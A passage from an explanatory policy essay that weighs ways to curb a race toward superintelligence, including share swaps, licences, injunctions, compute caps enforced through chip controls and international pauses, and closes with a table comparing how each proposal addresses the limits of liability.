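The objection from competition law is serious because companies that own large parts of each other may also raise prices or stop trying to improve their products. A government could limit the exchange to profits from general AI, but courts would then have to decide which profits counted. Sharing money also won't satisfy leaders who want to control general AI or keep it from someone they distrust. They might accept shared control, such as an agreement to merge projects near the end, if they trusted their rivals to honour it.

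Public ownership would do little to deter racing unless the public's shares were voted. Aguirre suggests that governments could tax AI companies and put some of the money into a fund that owns their shares and pays dividends to citizens, though he proposes this to spread AI's benefits rather than to slow a race. If the fund owned half of a company and never voted, the other owners would get half the prize and bear half the damages, so racing would be as attractive as before. A fund with equal stakes in every laboratory would gain nothing when one overtook another, so it would have good reason to vote for caution, but it would need enough votes to win.

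### Licences, injunctions and limits on speed

Bourgon told the Canadian committee that liability could be useful on the way to more capable AI, but "that's not going to ultimately solve the incentives for racing for superintelligence". He said he was speaking slightly outside his own field. Aguirre also thinks liability is the wrong main tool for preventing large-scale harm, but he values it because legislators could strengthen it more quickly than they could set up a new agency.

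A licence stops a company from acting until it meets certain conditions. Under Aguirre's plan, a developer could freely train a system with one of his three properties. It would have to register a system with two of them and pass independent audits before releasing it. For a system with all three, the developer would need government approval of a safety plan before training. Before release, it would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below a set level and include a shutdown switch that nobody could remove.

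An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop, can restrain both a company too poor to compensate its victims and one that could easily pay any fine. Aguirre proposes that the law specify when a judge could halt dangerous AI training or use. The court must still act in time, and a judge may hesitate to stop a valuable project over a danger that experts dispute. Clear conditions set in advance would make that decision easier.

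Licences and injunctions can make individual systems safer, but companies can still race towards approval. A binding limit on speed affects the race more directly because, as in Gan's model, no company can then get ahead by hurrying.

Aguirre would limit the computing that goes into a model to 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which it runs to 10²⁰ operations per second. No existing model had used 10²⁷ operations when he wrote in March 2025. He prefers to limit computing because officials can measure it and only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Such limits also don't require certifying an advanced system as safe, which nobody yet knows how to do.

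If a limit were enforced only by fines, a company might pay them for the chance to win. Aguirre proposes putting controls in the chips themselves. Large groups of chips would need regular permission from an outside authority to keep working, and the authority could withhold it from a company that broke the rules. Enforcement would not depend on collecting money, and it would take effect before the company became too powerful to stop.

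Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years a company could do the same work with about a sixteenth of the computing. The authority would therefore have to keep lowering the limit and, as chips improved, monitor smaller and smaller groups of them.

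A limit in one country would also leave companies elsewhere free to continue. Aguirre proposes that the United States pause the largest training runs first and negotiate with China and others, warning them that it may resume if they don't join. This warning gives other countries a reason to cooperate only if they believe the United States would otherwise win the race.

The table shows how far each proposal addresses the four reasons liability may fail.

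| Proposal | Losses have a ceiling | The prize is very large | A catastrophe hurts everyone | Nobody can enforce a later judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | Raises the ceiling | Little effect | Helps for accidents the courts survive | No help |
| Compulsory insurance | Raises the ceiling slightly | Little effect, unless insurers refuse cover | Helps, as premiums fall on those who deploy | Helps, as companies pay first |
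| Fee per training run | Stops companies that can't pay | Needs a surcharge | Helps, as only the trainer pays | Helps, as companies pay first |
| Collateral for uncertified release | Limited by what a company can post | Helps if large enough | Helps, as only the deployer pays | Helps, as others already hold the money |
| Shared residual liability | Pays victims more, but doesn't deter the culprit more | Helps only if rivals agree to slow down | Can make racing worse | No help |
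| Strict, joint and several liability | Adds partners' assets | Little effect | Helps for accidents the courts survive | No help |
| Personal liability | Adds executives' wealth and the threat of prison | Prison may help | Helps for accidents the courts survive | No help |
| Windfall clauses and share swaps | No direct effect | Helps | Helps, as waiting pays more | Share swaps may help, promises may not |
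| Licences and injunctions | Avoid the problem | Help only if they stop or delay a system | Help if they bind everyone | Help if enforced early |
| Binding limits on speed | Avoid the problem | Help most if they bind everyone | Help if they bind everyone | Help if enforced early |
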